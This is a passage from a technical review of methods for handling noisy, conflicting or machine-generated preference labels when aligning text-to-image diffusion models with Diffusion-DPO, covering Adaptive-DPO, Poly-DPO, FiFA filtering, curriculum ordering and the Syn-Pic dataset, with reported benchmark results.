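Conflicting pairs harm training in a different way. Jang and colleagues trained two SD1.5 models, one on random pairs and one on conflicting pairs only, each using 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2. Averaged over six automatic judges, the model trained on random pairs beat the base model 66.7% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the model trained on conflicting pairs. They also measured how often the policy's implicit reward agreed with the aesthetic score on pairs where that score disagreed with the human label. During training, this agreement fell to 35% with random pairs and 30% with conflicting pairs, both well below chance.

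Reversing the labels of these pairs would only harm a different quality. Jang and colleagues instead gave the network five labels for each pair, one from humans and four from reward models, and trained it to respond to each separately. With the same conflicting pairs, this model won 77.0% of comparisons. Some of the improvement comes from the extra information, because four of the six judges were also used to make the labels. But the model also won 74.0% and 74.3% of comparisons under the other two, ImageReward and MPS, against 62.6% and 68.1% for Diffusion-DPO on random pairs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for text, where keeping informative conflicts worked better than replacing them with pairs on which all objectives agreed. Removing conflicting pairs is still simpler for ordinary Diffusion-DPO, and a later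 section compares ways to do it.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

If engineers know how often labels are reversed, they can build the rate into the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for language models. Write $L$ for the ordinary loss on a pair as labelled, and $L'$ for the loss with the two outputs swapped. An older remedy, conservative DPO, uses the mixture $(1-e)L + eL'$. This amounts to a soft label of $1-e$, and it leaves the average loss biased. Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the swapped term instead:

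$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

The worked pair shows why this removes the bias. Its margin is 1.0, so $L = 0.31$ and $L' = 1.31$. With $e = 0.2$, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the label is right and 1.65 when it is flipped. Four labels in five are right, so the average corrected loss is $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65 = 0.31$, which is the loss on clean data. The two are equal for any margin.

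The correction works only on average. It adds $e/(1-2e)$, here 0.33, to every gradient weight. This raises the weight of the correctly labelled pair from 0.27 to 0.60 and that of the flipped pair from 0.73 to 1.06, so each wrong label does more harm than before. Training still goes in the right direction because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones. The average weight is $0.8 \times 0.60 - 0.2 \times 1.06 = 0.27$, the same as the correctly labelled pair's weight before the correction.

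The added weight doesn't fade as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing apart the two scores of any pair that has only one label, and the loss on that pair falls without limit. This side effect could matter for images because, as the first section explained, the margin in Diffusion-DPO can widen while the policy gets worse at denoising both images.

The formula breaks down as the flip rate approaches one half, because the denominator goes to zero and the corrected loss becomes a small difference between two very large terms.

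| Flip rate | Uncorrected margin for $p = 0.9$ | Factor on $L$ | Factor on $L'$ | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.05 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.32 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.16 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 100 times |

The last column follows from a bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for a simplified class of policies, where the amount of data must grow as $1/(1-2e)^2$. At 50% the labels contain no information. Just below 50%, a small mistake in the assumed rate matters a lot because the factor $1/(1-2e)$ doubles between 40% and 45%. In practice nobody knows the rate, so Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

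Results so far are mixed. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. The debiased loss reached an average reward of 0.99, as good as training on clean labels, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Luo and colleagues ran a harder test with general chat prompts, comparing each method with DPO trained on unflipped labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO won 34.5% of these comparisons, the debiased loss 40.0% and conservative DPO 29.9%, although the last two were given the true flip rate.

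The benefit for images has been small. In Zhang and colleagues' SD1.5 experiment, the debiased loss raised ImageReward from 0.05 to 0.11 when 10% of the labels were flipped, and from −0.05 to −0.02 when 30% were. With the original labels, it scored 0.20 against 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO. It also scored slightly higher on most metrics for both SD1.5 and SDXL, although Zhang and colleagues write that the method brings no improvement on real data.

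The assumption that every pair has the same chance of a wrong label is probably a weakness, because people mislabel some pairs more often than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore gives each example its own flip probability. The problem is worse with labels from a model, whose errors follow patterns, as *DeDPO* points out.

### Adaptive-DPO

Zhang and colleagues use a method called Adaptive-DPO to try to find the doubtful pairs during training, without knowing the flip rate. It relies on an observation from image classification that networks tend to learn the correctly labelled majority before the mislabelled examples. A partly trained policy can therefore give some indication of which labels don't fit the rest.

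The procedure compares several versions of the policy, namely the current one and running averages of its earlier weights. For each pair it computes two numbers. One, $c$, is high when the versions on average order the images against the label. The other, $s$, is the variance of their margins, which is high when the versions disagree about the pair. Zhang and colleagues call these "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the method uses no information about annotators. Multiplying them gives a score $u = s \times c$, and the loss for the pair is then scaled by

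$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}$$

With $k_1 = 10$, the value used for SD1.5, a pair with $u = 0.1$ keeps half its weight and one with $u = 0.5$ keeps a sixth. A second change requires a larger margin from pairs with a low $u$, so that training continues longer on labels that seem trustworthy.

As a check, they reversed 20% of the labels and sorted the pairs by $u$. The share of reversed labels rose with $u$. But because $u$ is a product, it can miss some wrong labels. If all versions contradict a label equally strongly, $s$ is close to zero and so is $u$, and the pair keeps almost its full weight even though the label looks clearly wrong. This may be rare, since the versions will usually differ at least a little.

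Adaptive-DPO improved SD1.5 much more than SDXL. On SD1.5 with the original labels, it scored 0.43 on ImageReward, compared with 0.16 for Diffusion-DPO. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels reversed, it scored 0.39, 0.34 and 0.31, still above Diffusion-DPO with the original labels. On SDXL, the score rose only from 0.87 to 0.95, and the debiased loss reached 0.93.

Removing the margin term only lowers the SD1.5 score to 0.41, so nearly all of the gain comes from the weights. The score depends heavily on the exact weight formula. It was 0.21 with a square root in place of $u$ and 0.07 with a sigmoid weight, below ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler alternative, which did fairly well at 0.32. They relabelled the whole dataset by majority vote among the human label and four reward models, then trained with the ordinary loss. This took about 35 hours on eight GPUs, compared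 with 32 for Adaptive-DPO and 25 for Diffusion-DPO.

### Poly-DPO

Li, Wu and colleagues change the loss itself and don't try to score individual pairs. From here on, let $p$ be the probability that the policy assigns to the labelled order. Diffusion-DPO minimises $-\log p$, and Poly-DPO adds one term, which takes two lines of code:

$$L_{\text{Poly}} = -\log p + \alpha\,(1-p)$$

The name comes from writing $-\log p$ as a sum of powers of $(1-p)$, where the extra term changes the coefficient of the first power. Differentiating with respect to the margin gives a gradient weight of $(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$ in place of $(1-p)$. With a large positive $\alpha$, the weight is highest for pairs in the middle, not for those that the policy orders most wrongly. Setting its derivative, $\alpha - 1 - 2\alpha p$, to zero gives

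$$p = \frac{\alpha - 1}{2\alpha}$$

For $\alpha = 8$, the value that Li, Wu and colleagues chose for Pick-a-Pic v2, the peak is at $7/16$, or about 0.44.

| Probability of the labelled order | Diffusion-DPO weight | Poly-DPO weight, $\alpha = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

Under Poly-DPO, the correct label in the worked pair has a probability of 0.73 and a weight of 1.8, and the flipped label has a probability of 0.27 and a weight of 2.3. The flipped label is now only 1.25 times as strong as the correct one, down from 2.7 times. At a margin of 3, the ratio falls from 20 to about 3. Poly-DPO therefore limits the influence of labels to which the policy assigns a very low probability, whatever the reason.

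Poly-DPO doesn't lower any of the weights in the table. At the start of training, when every pair has $p = 0.5$, its gradient is five times as large as Diffusion-DPO's. Some of the benefit could therefore come from faster learning, and Poly-DPO did converge in 4,500 steps instead of 8,000. But speed can't explain all of it, because Diffusion-DPO's scores levelled off lower in the same experiment.

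With Pick-a-Pic v2 as the training set for both methods, Li, Wu and colleagues report these GenEval scores:

| GenEval (%) | SD1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SD1.5, Poly-DPO | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, Poly-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 43.00 | 49.87 | 58.02 | 60.34 |
| Two objects | 39.90 | 46.46 | 82.58 | 82.83 |
| Counting | 38.75 | 51.25 | 49.06 | 46.25 |
| Colours | 75.53 | 87.23 | 85.11 | 87.23 |
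| Colour on the right object | 3.75 | 14.00 | 18.50 | 31.00 |

SD1.5 improves on all of these, including the two tests on which ordinary Diffusion-DPO had helped little or not at all. SDXL improves mostly at putting colours on the right objects and becomes slightly worse at counting. On the long prompts of DPG-Bench, SD1.5 rises from 63.3 to 67.0 and SDXL only from 75.1 to 75.7. As with Adaptive-DPO, the weaker model gains much more.

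GenEval is also the fairer test here, because Li, Wu and colleagues found $\alpha = 8$ by trying ten values, and their published comparison of settings used 1,200 prompts from the same test sets as their later reward scores. One of those scores, ImageReward on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, rises from 0.30 to 0.68.

*ViPO* suggests that when the best $\alpha$ for a dataset is large and positive, the labels are noisy or conflicting. On its own pairs, the best value was close to zero. But the SD1.5 model used there had already gone through SFT, which may explain part of the difference.

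A better score doesn't show that a method has identified which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues could check this in their language-model experiment because they had reversed some labels themselves. Their method gives each pair a reliability weight, and on average 40% of its total correction fell on reversed pairs. For another method, PLC-DPO, the figure was 20%, no better than correcting pairs at random. Yet the two performed equally well, each winning about 54% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels. Both also beat DPO slightly when no labels had been reversed. The original dataset may have contained errors that both methods corrected, or treating difficult pairs more softly may help in general. Either explanation could also apply to Adaptive-DPO and Poly-DPO.

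### Minority tastes

Corrections that favor the policy's prediction over the label also raise a question of fairness. The two can conflict just because few people share the taste behind the label. The cat-girl pair split 18 to 7, so a policy that fits all 25 votes learns a probability of 72% for the majority's choice and a margin of 0.94. If each of the seven minority votes counts half, the probability rises to 84% and the margin to 1.64. The policy then overestimates how widely the majority's view was shared, although nobody in this example made a mistake.

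Zhang and colleagues acknowledge doing this. They call such preferences valid but niche, and they designed the variance term in Adaptive-DPO partly to detect them. They argue that "correct" and "wrong" are often hard to define for images, so they aim to find the label that best matches the general public's preference. They also think both kinds of minority label harm training, because they give the policy contradictory training signals.

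That is a reasonable defence for a model that has a single default style and knows nothing about its user, but it is less convincing as an account of the evidence. Their pilot study reversed labels at random, which imitates accidental errors, so it can't show that sincere minority preferences do the same harm. The automatic judges that measured the improvement were also fitted to pooled preferences, so serving unusual tastes well would do little to raise a model's score.

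Down-weighting adds to a bias toward majority preferences that ordinary DPO already has. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained two small language models with ordinary DPO on data with conflicting opinions. The models leaned toward the majority and learned minority preferences poorly.

When each pair has only one anonymous label, a careless click can't be distinguished from an unusual taste. Asking the same person again would expose many of the careless clicks, and grouping labels by user would show whether someone's odd choices follow a pattern. Pick-a-Pic v1 has the user identifiers needed to group labels this way, but Adaptive-DPO and Poly-DPO don't use them.

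## Selecting and ordering pairs

Adaptive-DPO and Poly-DPO keep every pair but change how much each one counts in the loss. A team can also keep the loss unchanged and train on only some of the pairs, or present them in a chosen order. Selecting or ordering pairs doesn't change the images or the human labels.

### Pairs on which several scorers agree

Diffusion-DPO adds noise to both images in a pair and assumes that people's preference between the original images still holds for the noisy ones. In *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) explain how this assumption can fail when each image is better in a different respect. Suppose a user preferred one image for its fine detail, although the rejected image matches the prompt better. Heavy noise hides the detail, so the rejected image may now be better, but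 training still treats it as worse.

Such pairs are common in Pick-a-Pic v1. Nearly half of the preferred images have a lower aesthetic score than the rejected image. About 40% have a lower CLIP score, and about as many have a lower VQAScore, which also measures the match with the prompt. Over 70% have a lower score on at least one of aesthetics and CLIP. That is about the share expected if the two scores were unrelated, since $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.70$.

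Multi-Preference Consistent Filtering, that paper's remedy, keeps a pair only if the preferred image scores at least as high as the rejected one on both CLIP and VQAScore. For the aesthetic score, Zhang, Da and colleagues tried three rules, which let the preferred image score at most 0, 0.5 or 1 point below the rejected one. They used the remaining pairs to train a reward model, built from SD1.5, that scores noisy images directly. They then used this model to pick the best and worst of the policy's own noisy samples, and trained the policy on those.

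| Allowed aesthetic deficit | Pairs kept | Share | Aesthetic score | GenEval (%) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 511,840 | 100% | 5.77 | 45.7 | 21.49 |
| 0 | 101,573 | 20% | 6.39 | 45.8 | 21.61 |
| 0.5 | 168,539 | 33% | 5.95 | 48.4 | 21.69 |
| 1 | 201,885 | 39% | 5.75 | 48.6 | 21.47 |

The strictest rule gives the cleanest pairs by its own standard, but the resulting policy makes attractive pictures and follows the prompt hardly better than one trained without a filter. The cause is the reward model, whose score gaps under this rule correlated at 0.49 with the aesthetic gaps and only 0.10 with the CLIP gaps. Under the loosest rule, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.45.

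Zhang, Da and colleagues point out that a diffusion model, unlike CLIP, has not been explicitly trained to match images to text, so it easily overfits to how pictures look. The strictest filter makes this more likely because the preferred image is never the less attractive one, and a network can get almost every label right without using the prompt. Allowing the preferred image to score up to half a point lower on attractiveness prevents the network from relying on looks alone.

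The policy in this experiment never trained directly on the filtered pairs, so the table is only indirect evidence about Diffusion-DPO. But a policy is also a diffusion model and could learn the same shortcut.

### Selecting by gap, prompt quality and variety

An agreement filter ignores the size of the difference. A pair passes even if the preferred image is ahead by a hair on every score. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, rank pairs mainly by that size. Their method, FiFA, gives each pair the value

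$$|r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)| + a\,q(c) + b\,\log d(c)$$

and trains on the 5,000 pairs with the highest values. Here $r$ is the score from a reward model, and $q(c)$ is a mark from 0 to 10 that a language model gives the prompt. The distance $d(c)$ from the prompt to its near neighbours in the dataset is large for unusual prompts. The weights $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5. FiFA also takes at most five pairs per prompt, and doubles this limit if it can't otherwise find enough.

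The two prompt terms correct for a side effect of selecting by gap alone. When Yang and colleagues did this, the average mark of the prompts fell from 6.81 to 5.71 and their vocabulary narrowed. The language model also gives a zero to sexual or violent prompts. To measure the effect on harmful images, the team generated 200 images for each of three prompts, such as "a woman standing", and labelled the harmful ones by hand. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 raised the rate of harmful images by at least 30% for every prompt, while training on FiFA's selection lowered it below the original model's rate.

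The next table gives scores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, multiplied by 100. PickScore measured the gaps in Pick-a-Pic v2, and HPSv2 measured them in HPDv2.

| Model and dataset | PickScore: base | All pairs | FiFA | HPSv2: base | All pairs | FiFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 20.82 | 21.19 | 21.64 | 26.26 | 26.37 | 26.95 |
| SDXL, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 22.23 | 22.73 | 22.76 | 26.85 | 27.32 | 27.42 |
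| SD1.5, HPDv2 | 20.82 | 20.91 | 20.90 | 26.11 | 26.46 | 27.03 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.28 | 22.32 | 22.24 | 26.85 | 26.98 | 27.26 |

FiFA selected 0.6% of the pairs in Pick-a-Pic, and training on them worked at least as well as training on the whole dataset. For SDXL, training took 18 GPU hours instead of 1,760. Part of the gain may come from the training settings, because the FiFA runs with SD1.5 used a learning rate ten times that of the full-dataset runs and batches of 128 pairs instead of 2,048.

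Comparisons between selection rules are better evidence. On SD1.5, pairs with large gaps did much better than random pairs, and pairs with small gaps did worst. Choosing pairs whose preferred image had a high score also did worse than FiFA, so a good preferred image is not enough without a clear difference between the two images. Prompt quality and variety had little effect alone but helped slightly when combined with large gaps. Results improved as the selection grew to 5,000 pairs and then declined. Yang and colleagues suggest that smaller sets cause overfitting to a few prompts, while larger ones include pairs with small gaps or poor prompts.

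### How far apart the two images should be

A model learns little from near-ties because their labels almost cancel out. With a true score gap of 0.2, the higher-scoring image is preferred 55% of the time, so over many such pairs the starting gradient weight of 0.5 averages out to a net 0.05. With a gap of 3, the net weight is 0.45. Yang and colleagues found that most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have small PickScore gaps, and that the two images in such pairs usually differ only in style.

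A very wide gap creates a different problem, because the policy can order the pair correctly without learning anything useful. Li, Wu and colleagues created an extreme case by fine-tuning SD1.5 on the preferred images of the *ViPO* dataset, then shuffling the rejected images within each batch. A prompt for a wolf in armour could then have a picture of a restroom as its rejected image, and the model could tell the two images apart just because one is unrelated to the prompt.

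Ordinary Diffusion-DPO quickly became overconfident on these pairs. It overfitted to reproducing the preferred images and didn't learn what made them better than the original rejected images. Poly-DPO with a negative $\alpha$ improved HPSv2.1 scores on 1,200 prompts. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the gradient weight of every pair, but more so for pairs that the model already orders correctly. With $\alpha = -0.5$, a new pair loses a quarter of its ordinary weight, and a pair that the model orders correctly with a probability of 0.95 loses almost half.

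This is consistent with FiFA's preference for large gaps, because even the widest gaps in Pick-a-Pic are between two attempts at the same prompt. In one of FiFA's examples, the user asked for a cat knight and one of the two images has no cat. The difference is obvious, but SD1.5 does make this mistake, so the policy can learn from it. An image made for another prompt rarely resembles any mistake the policy would make.

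Zhang, Da and colleagues checked the score gap when choosing pairs from the policy's noisy intermediate samples. They converted the best and worst scores into two probabilities that add up to 1, and used the pair only if the probabilities differed by more than a threshold.

| Threshold | Odds at the threshold | GenEval (%) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65 to 35 | 46.8 | 21.22 | 0.51 |
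| 0.4 | 70 to 30 | 48.3 | 21.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 75 to 25 | 48.4 | 21.57 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 80 to 20 | 48.0 | 21.35 | 0.55 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the best results on all three measures. Results are worse at 0.6, but this may be because a higher threshold leaves fewer pairs to train on, rather than because wide gaps are harmful. For part of their video dataset, Li, Wu and colleagues removed the pairs with the smallest score differences, which they considered ambiguous, and those with the largest, which they considered trivial.

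### From easy pairs to hard ones

Another option is to keep both obvious and subtle pairs and train on the obvious ones first. This is a form of curriculum learning, which trains a network on easy examples before difficult ones. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024) apply it to DPO in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* and call the method Curriculum-DPO. They expect the model to learn coarse differences before subtle ones.

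A reward model ranks all the images for a prompt, and pairs that are further apart in the ranking count as easier. Eleven images form 55 pairs. With five levels of difficulty, the easiest level contains the 3 pairs that are 9 or 10 places apart, and the hardest contains the 19 that are 1 or 2 places apart. Croitoru and colleagues used differences in score instead of rank in their experiments. Training starts with the easiest level and adds the next one every 400 steps, without removing the earlier ones.

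They compared this with DPO on randomly drawn pairs, using three reward models in separate runs. One measures text alignment by having a vision-language model caption the image and comparing the caption with the prompt. The other two are the aesthetic predictor and HPSv2. In each run, the same reward model ranked the images and scored the result. The table shows results for SD1.5 on simple prompts about animals and on a subset of Pick-a-Pic.

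| Prompts | Measure | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Text alignment | 0.680 | 0.761 | 0.770 |
| Animals | Aesthetic score | 5.52 | 5.71 | 5.82 |
| Animals | HPSv2 | 0.278 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Text alignment | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.541 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Aesthetic score | 5.67 | 5.76 | 5.80 |
| Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2 | 0.267 | 0.273 | 0.278 |

The Pick-a-Pic rows matter most because people had already chosen the winners and the reward model only determined each pair's difficulty. The curriculum increased the gain in aesthetic score by about 44% and roughly doubled the other two gains.

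The curriculum helps less when there are few images to rank. Croitoru and colleagues also trained a latent consistency model, a fast variant of SD1.5, on the 200 DrawBench prompts. The curriculum raised the aesthetic score from 6.04 to 6.18 with 500 images per prompt, but only from 5.96 to 6.00 with five.

It is less certain that the order itself produced these gains. The model trains on a restricted set of pairs for only 1,600 of the 10,000 steps, and draws from all the pairs at random for the other 8,400. Easy pairs are also available for longer, so with five levels of equal size, the model sees an average pair from the easiest level about 50% more often than one from the hardest. Either drawing pairs at random with those same frequencies or training from hard to easy would show whether the order matters, but the published ablations compare the curriculum only with uniform random sampling.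 Croitoru and colleagues also exclude pairs below a minimum gap. If the random baseline kept them, part of the gain comes from selection.

A later version, *Curriculum-DPO++* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2026), also changes the network during training. Both versions use LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how much they can change its behaviour. *Curriculum-DPO++* starts with a low rank and trains matrices in only the innermost layers, then raises the rank and adds layers as the pairs get harder. This is meant to keep a large network from overfitting to the easy pairs.

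On DrawBench, SD1.5 had an aesthetic score of 5.62 when trained on pairs in random order and 5.71 with Curriculum-DPO. Also increasing the rank raised the Curriculum-DPO score to 5.74, adding layers instead raised it to 5.80, and doing both raised it to 5.88. Growing the network in both ways therefore added about twice as much as ordering the pairs did. However, the listed settings show that the SD1.5 matrices end at rank 16 in the new method and have rank 8 in Curriculum-DPO, so some of the improvement may come from extra capacity.

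### Does the filter bring in its own taste?

All these methods use a reward model to choose or order pairs, which weakens the main argument for human labels, because a filter can introduce the reward model's preferences without changing any labels. Suppose people chose the more attractive image in 60 of 100 pairs and the more faithful but plainer one in the other 40. A filter that requires the winner to be at least as attractive as the loser keeps only the 60. Every remaining label is a real person's choice, but the more attractive image now wins every pair in the dataset. The strictest rule of Zhang, Da and colleagues had much the same effect.

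FiFA is less exposed to this because it uses only the absolute value of the reward gap. If PickScore is much higher for the image that the user rejected, the pair can still be selected, and it keeps the user's label. The reward model still influenced the HPDv2 results. Selecting pairs by HPSv2 gaps raised the HPSv2 score well above that of training on all pairs, but PickScore didn't improve, and for SDXL it ended slightly below the base model's.

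The evidence from human ratings is mixed. Yang and colleagues had three annotators compare SDXL images for each of 400 prompts. The annotators preferred the FiFA model 54.8% of the time and the model trained on all pairs 37.0%. Since the two models' PickScores were almost equal, the filter seems to have done more than raise the score from its own reward model, although the difference in training settings may have affected this result too.

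In the study by Croitoru and colleagues, nine people rated images from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had made them. DPO on randomly ordered pairs raised SD1.5's aesthetic score from the reward model but lowered its average human rating for aesthetics from 3.51 to 2.91. With the curriculum, the rating was 3.66, slightly above the original model's. The raters were collaborators, relatives and friends of the researchers, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that a model's reward score can rise while people's ratings of its images fall.

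Croitoru and colleagues also tried a curriculum that needs no reward model. They generate the preferred image from the full prompt and the rejected one after blanking out part of the prompt's numerical representation, reducing the blanked share from 90% to 10%. On the animal prompts, this raised SD1.5's text alignment from 0.680 to 0.746 and its HPSv2 score to 0.289, compared with 0.286 for the curriculum that used HPSv2 to rank pairs. But the method makes new pairs and can't sort existing ones.

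For existing human pairs that several people have judged, the votes could replace the reward model as a measure of the gap between the two images. In HPDv3, for example, this measure would be the share of annotators who chose the winner. Pick-a-Pic has only one vote per pair, so researchers who filter it use a reward model.

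## Pairs ranked by reward models and vision-language models

FiFA and the curriculum methods use a reward model to choose or order pairs that people have already labelled. Reward models can also supply the labels. Nobody then has to look at the images, so a team can make a new dataset whenever better generators appear. But the policy will learn the reward models' mistakes. Most published comparisons with human pairs also change both the images and the labels, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels.

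### How Syn-Pic ranks four images

Karthik and colleagues built Syn-Pic by generating one image for each of the 58,000 prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2 with each of four models: SDXL, SD3-Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. This produced 232,000 images, a quarter of the number in Pick-a-Pic v2. They scored every image with five networks. Four of these, HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore and ImageReward, were trained on human comparisons. The fifth score, VQAScore, is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" when the question is whether the image shows the prompt.

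The five scores have different scales, so Syn-Pic counts wins instead of averaging them. Each reward model compares every image with the others for the same prompt. With $n$ reward models and $k$ images, an image that wins $C_i$ of these comparisons gets the score

$$\phi(x_i) = \frac{C_i}{n\,(k-1)}$$

With five reward models and four images, the denominator is 15. Suppose the reward models rank images A to D as follows:

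| Reward model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | A | B | C | D |
| MPS | A | C | B | D |
| PickScore | B | A | C | D |
| ImageReward | A | C | B | D |
| VQAScore | C | D | B | A |

An image gets three wins for ranking first, two for second and one for third. Image A has 11 wins (a score of 0.73), C has 9 (0.60), B has 8 (0.53) and D has 2 (0.13). The four images form six pairs, and the higher-scoring image in each pair is preferred.

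Counting wins gives each reward model the same influence, but a tiny lead in score counts as much as a huge one. It also hides disagreements between the models. Image A comes first overall although VQAScore ranks it last. If A is a beautiful picture that leaves out half of the prompt, all three of its pairs are conflicting pairs, like many in Pick-a-Pic.

Karthik and colleagues keep the scores as well as the order because their loss, RankDPO, uses both. It trains on all the images for a prompt together and gives more weight to pairs that are far apart. In the example, ordinary DPO would treat A against D and C against B alike, but RankDPO gives the first pair about 36 times as much weight as the second, on which the reward models split three to two.

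### Separating the images from their order

Karthik and colleagues trained SDXL on several versions of the data and tested it on the long prompts of DPG-Bench. The main measure, DSG, turns each prompt into questions and calculates the percentage that a question-answering model answers correctly from the image. Another multimodal model scores visual quality from 0 to 1.

| Training of SDXL | DSG | VQAScore | Visual quality |
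|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 84.33 | 0.72 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic images, random labels | 75.66 | 84.42 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Pick-a-Pic v2 | 76.74 | 85.67 | 0.74 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic images, HPSv2.1 labels | 78.04 | 86.22 | 0.83 |
| DPO, Syn-Pic images, five reward models | 78.84 | 86.27 | 0.81 |
| RankDPO, SDXL images only | 78.40 | 86.76 | 0.74 |
| RankDPO, Syn-Pic | 79.26 | 87.52 | 0.81 |

In the row with random labels, the order of the images carries no information, yet training on them still gains 1.01 points. DPO with five reward models gains 4.19 points on the same images, so the other 3.18 points come from ranking them meaningfully.

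The improvement from random labels is surprising, because either image in a pair is equally likely to be marked as preferred, so the effects should cancel out. The gain may come from the images themselves, since some were made by generators better than SDXL. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar control for inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of a picture. Both images in each pair came from the model being trained, and random labels brought no clear gain.

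The gain could also be chance. Karthik and colleagues report a DPG-Bench score of 76.74 for SDXL after Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. Li, Wu and colleagues measured 75.12, apparently with the same released model. Both papers give 74.65 for the original SDXL. If two groups' scores for one model can differ by 1.6 points, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

Syn-Pic beats Pick-a-Pic by 2.1 points with ordinary DPO, but the two datasets differ in their images, resolution and labels. Training with random labels doesn't show which difference matters most, because it measures the effect of the images without a useful ranking, and better images may also make a useful ranking more informative. Testing this would require labeling Pick-a-Pic's images with the same five reward models.

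As the first section noted, SFT on Pick-a-Pic's preferred images lowered SDXL's PickScore. SFT on Syn-Pic's winners raises SDXL's DSG score to 76.56, achieving nearly half of DPO's gain, so these images are good enough for SDXL to copy. DPO, which also uses the losing images, scores 2.28 points higher than SFT.

The SDXL-only variant replaces the four generators with SDXL alone, run from different random starting points. The fair comparison is with RankDPO on the full dataset, since both use the same loss. The variant keeps about 80% of the gain in DSG but only 0.02 of the 0.09 gain in visual quality. Apparently, a set of SDXL images for the same prompt often includes one that follows the prompt better than the others, but rarely one as polished as a stronger model's output.

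Karthik and colleagues also asked people to choose between images for 450 DPG-Bench prompts, in a single judgment covering overall quality and match with the prompt. People preferred the RankDPO model over both the original SDXL and the version trained on Pick-a-Pic. This makes it less likely that the gains exist only in automatic scores, but the RankDPO model used new images, new labels and a new loss, so the comparison can't separate their effects. SD3-Medium, which had already been trained with DPO, also improved with RankDPO, from 70% to 74% on GenEval.

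### What the labels cost

The paper estimates that labelling Pick-a-Pic v2 costs $47,950, at five cents for each of 959,000 comparisons. It puts the cost of Syn-Pic at $185.60 for making the images and less than $20 for scoring them. Syn-Pic has about 348,000 pairs, so a Pick-a-Pic v2 pair costs roughly 85 times as much as a Syn-Pic pair.

The larger sum is what a team would have to pay crowd workers, not what Pick-a-Pic cost, because its users labelled pictures they were making for themselves. Generating and scoring Syn-Pic took ten days on one A100 GPU or the equivalent, or less than a dollar per GPU hour at a total of $200. Training SDXL with RankDPO took another six GPU days, compared with 30 for Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic.

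The estimate also leaves out the human labeling used to train the reward models. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic itself, so Syn-Pic partly reuses the labels it is meant to replace. Reuse reduces the need for new human labels, but reward models become outdated as their training images do. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore describes a new reward model trained on about 5 million human votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from over 100 generators. People still compare the images, but the trained model can then label any number of new pairs.

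### Earlier tests of machine labels

Wallace and colleagues had already tried machine labels in the original Diffusion-DPO paper. They kept Pick-a-Pic's images but replaced the users' choices with rankings from existing scoring networks. Karthik and colleagues describe this as a preliminary exploration, but its design has an advantage over theirs because the images stay the same, so any change in the result must come from the labels.

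The majority-vote relabelling by Zhang, Liu and colleagues was close to this design. SD1.5 trained on the new labels scored twice as high on ImageReward as it did with the original labels. Machine labels can therefore help even with old images, at least when another reward model scores the results.

A general vision-language model can also rank the images. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) used GPT-4 Vision to build VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million preferences on newly generated images. GPT-4 Vision rated each image for prompt-following, fidelity, aesthetics and harmlessness, and the average rating determined the ranking. Rating each aspect separately matched human choices better than asking the model directly which image was better.

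On two human datasets, GPT-4 Vision agreed with the human choice about 70% of the time. People agree with each other at similar rates, 65% on ImageRewardDB and 78% on HPDv2 according to its makers, though Ma and colleagues report a lower figure for HPDv2. Wu, Huang and Wei used D3PO to train SD1.5 separately on VisionPrefer and on each of three human datasets. In human ratings, the VisionPrefer model won or tied more than half of its comparisons with each of the other models. Because this count includes ties, it shows that the machine labels were competitive, but not that they were better.

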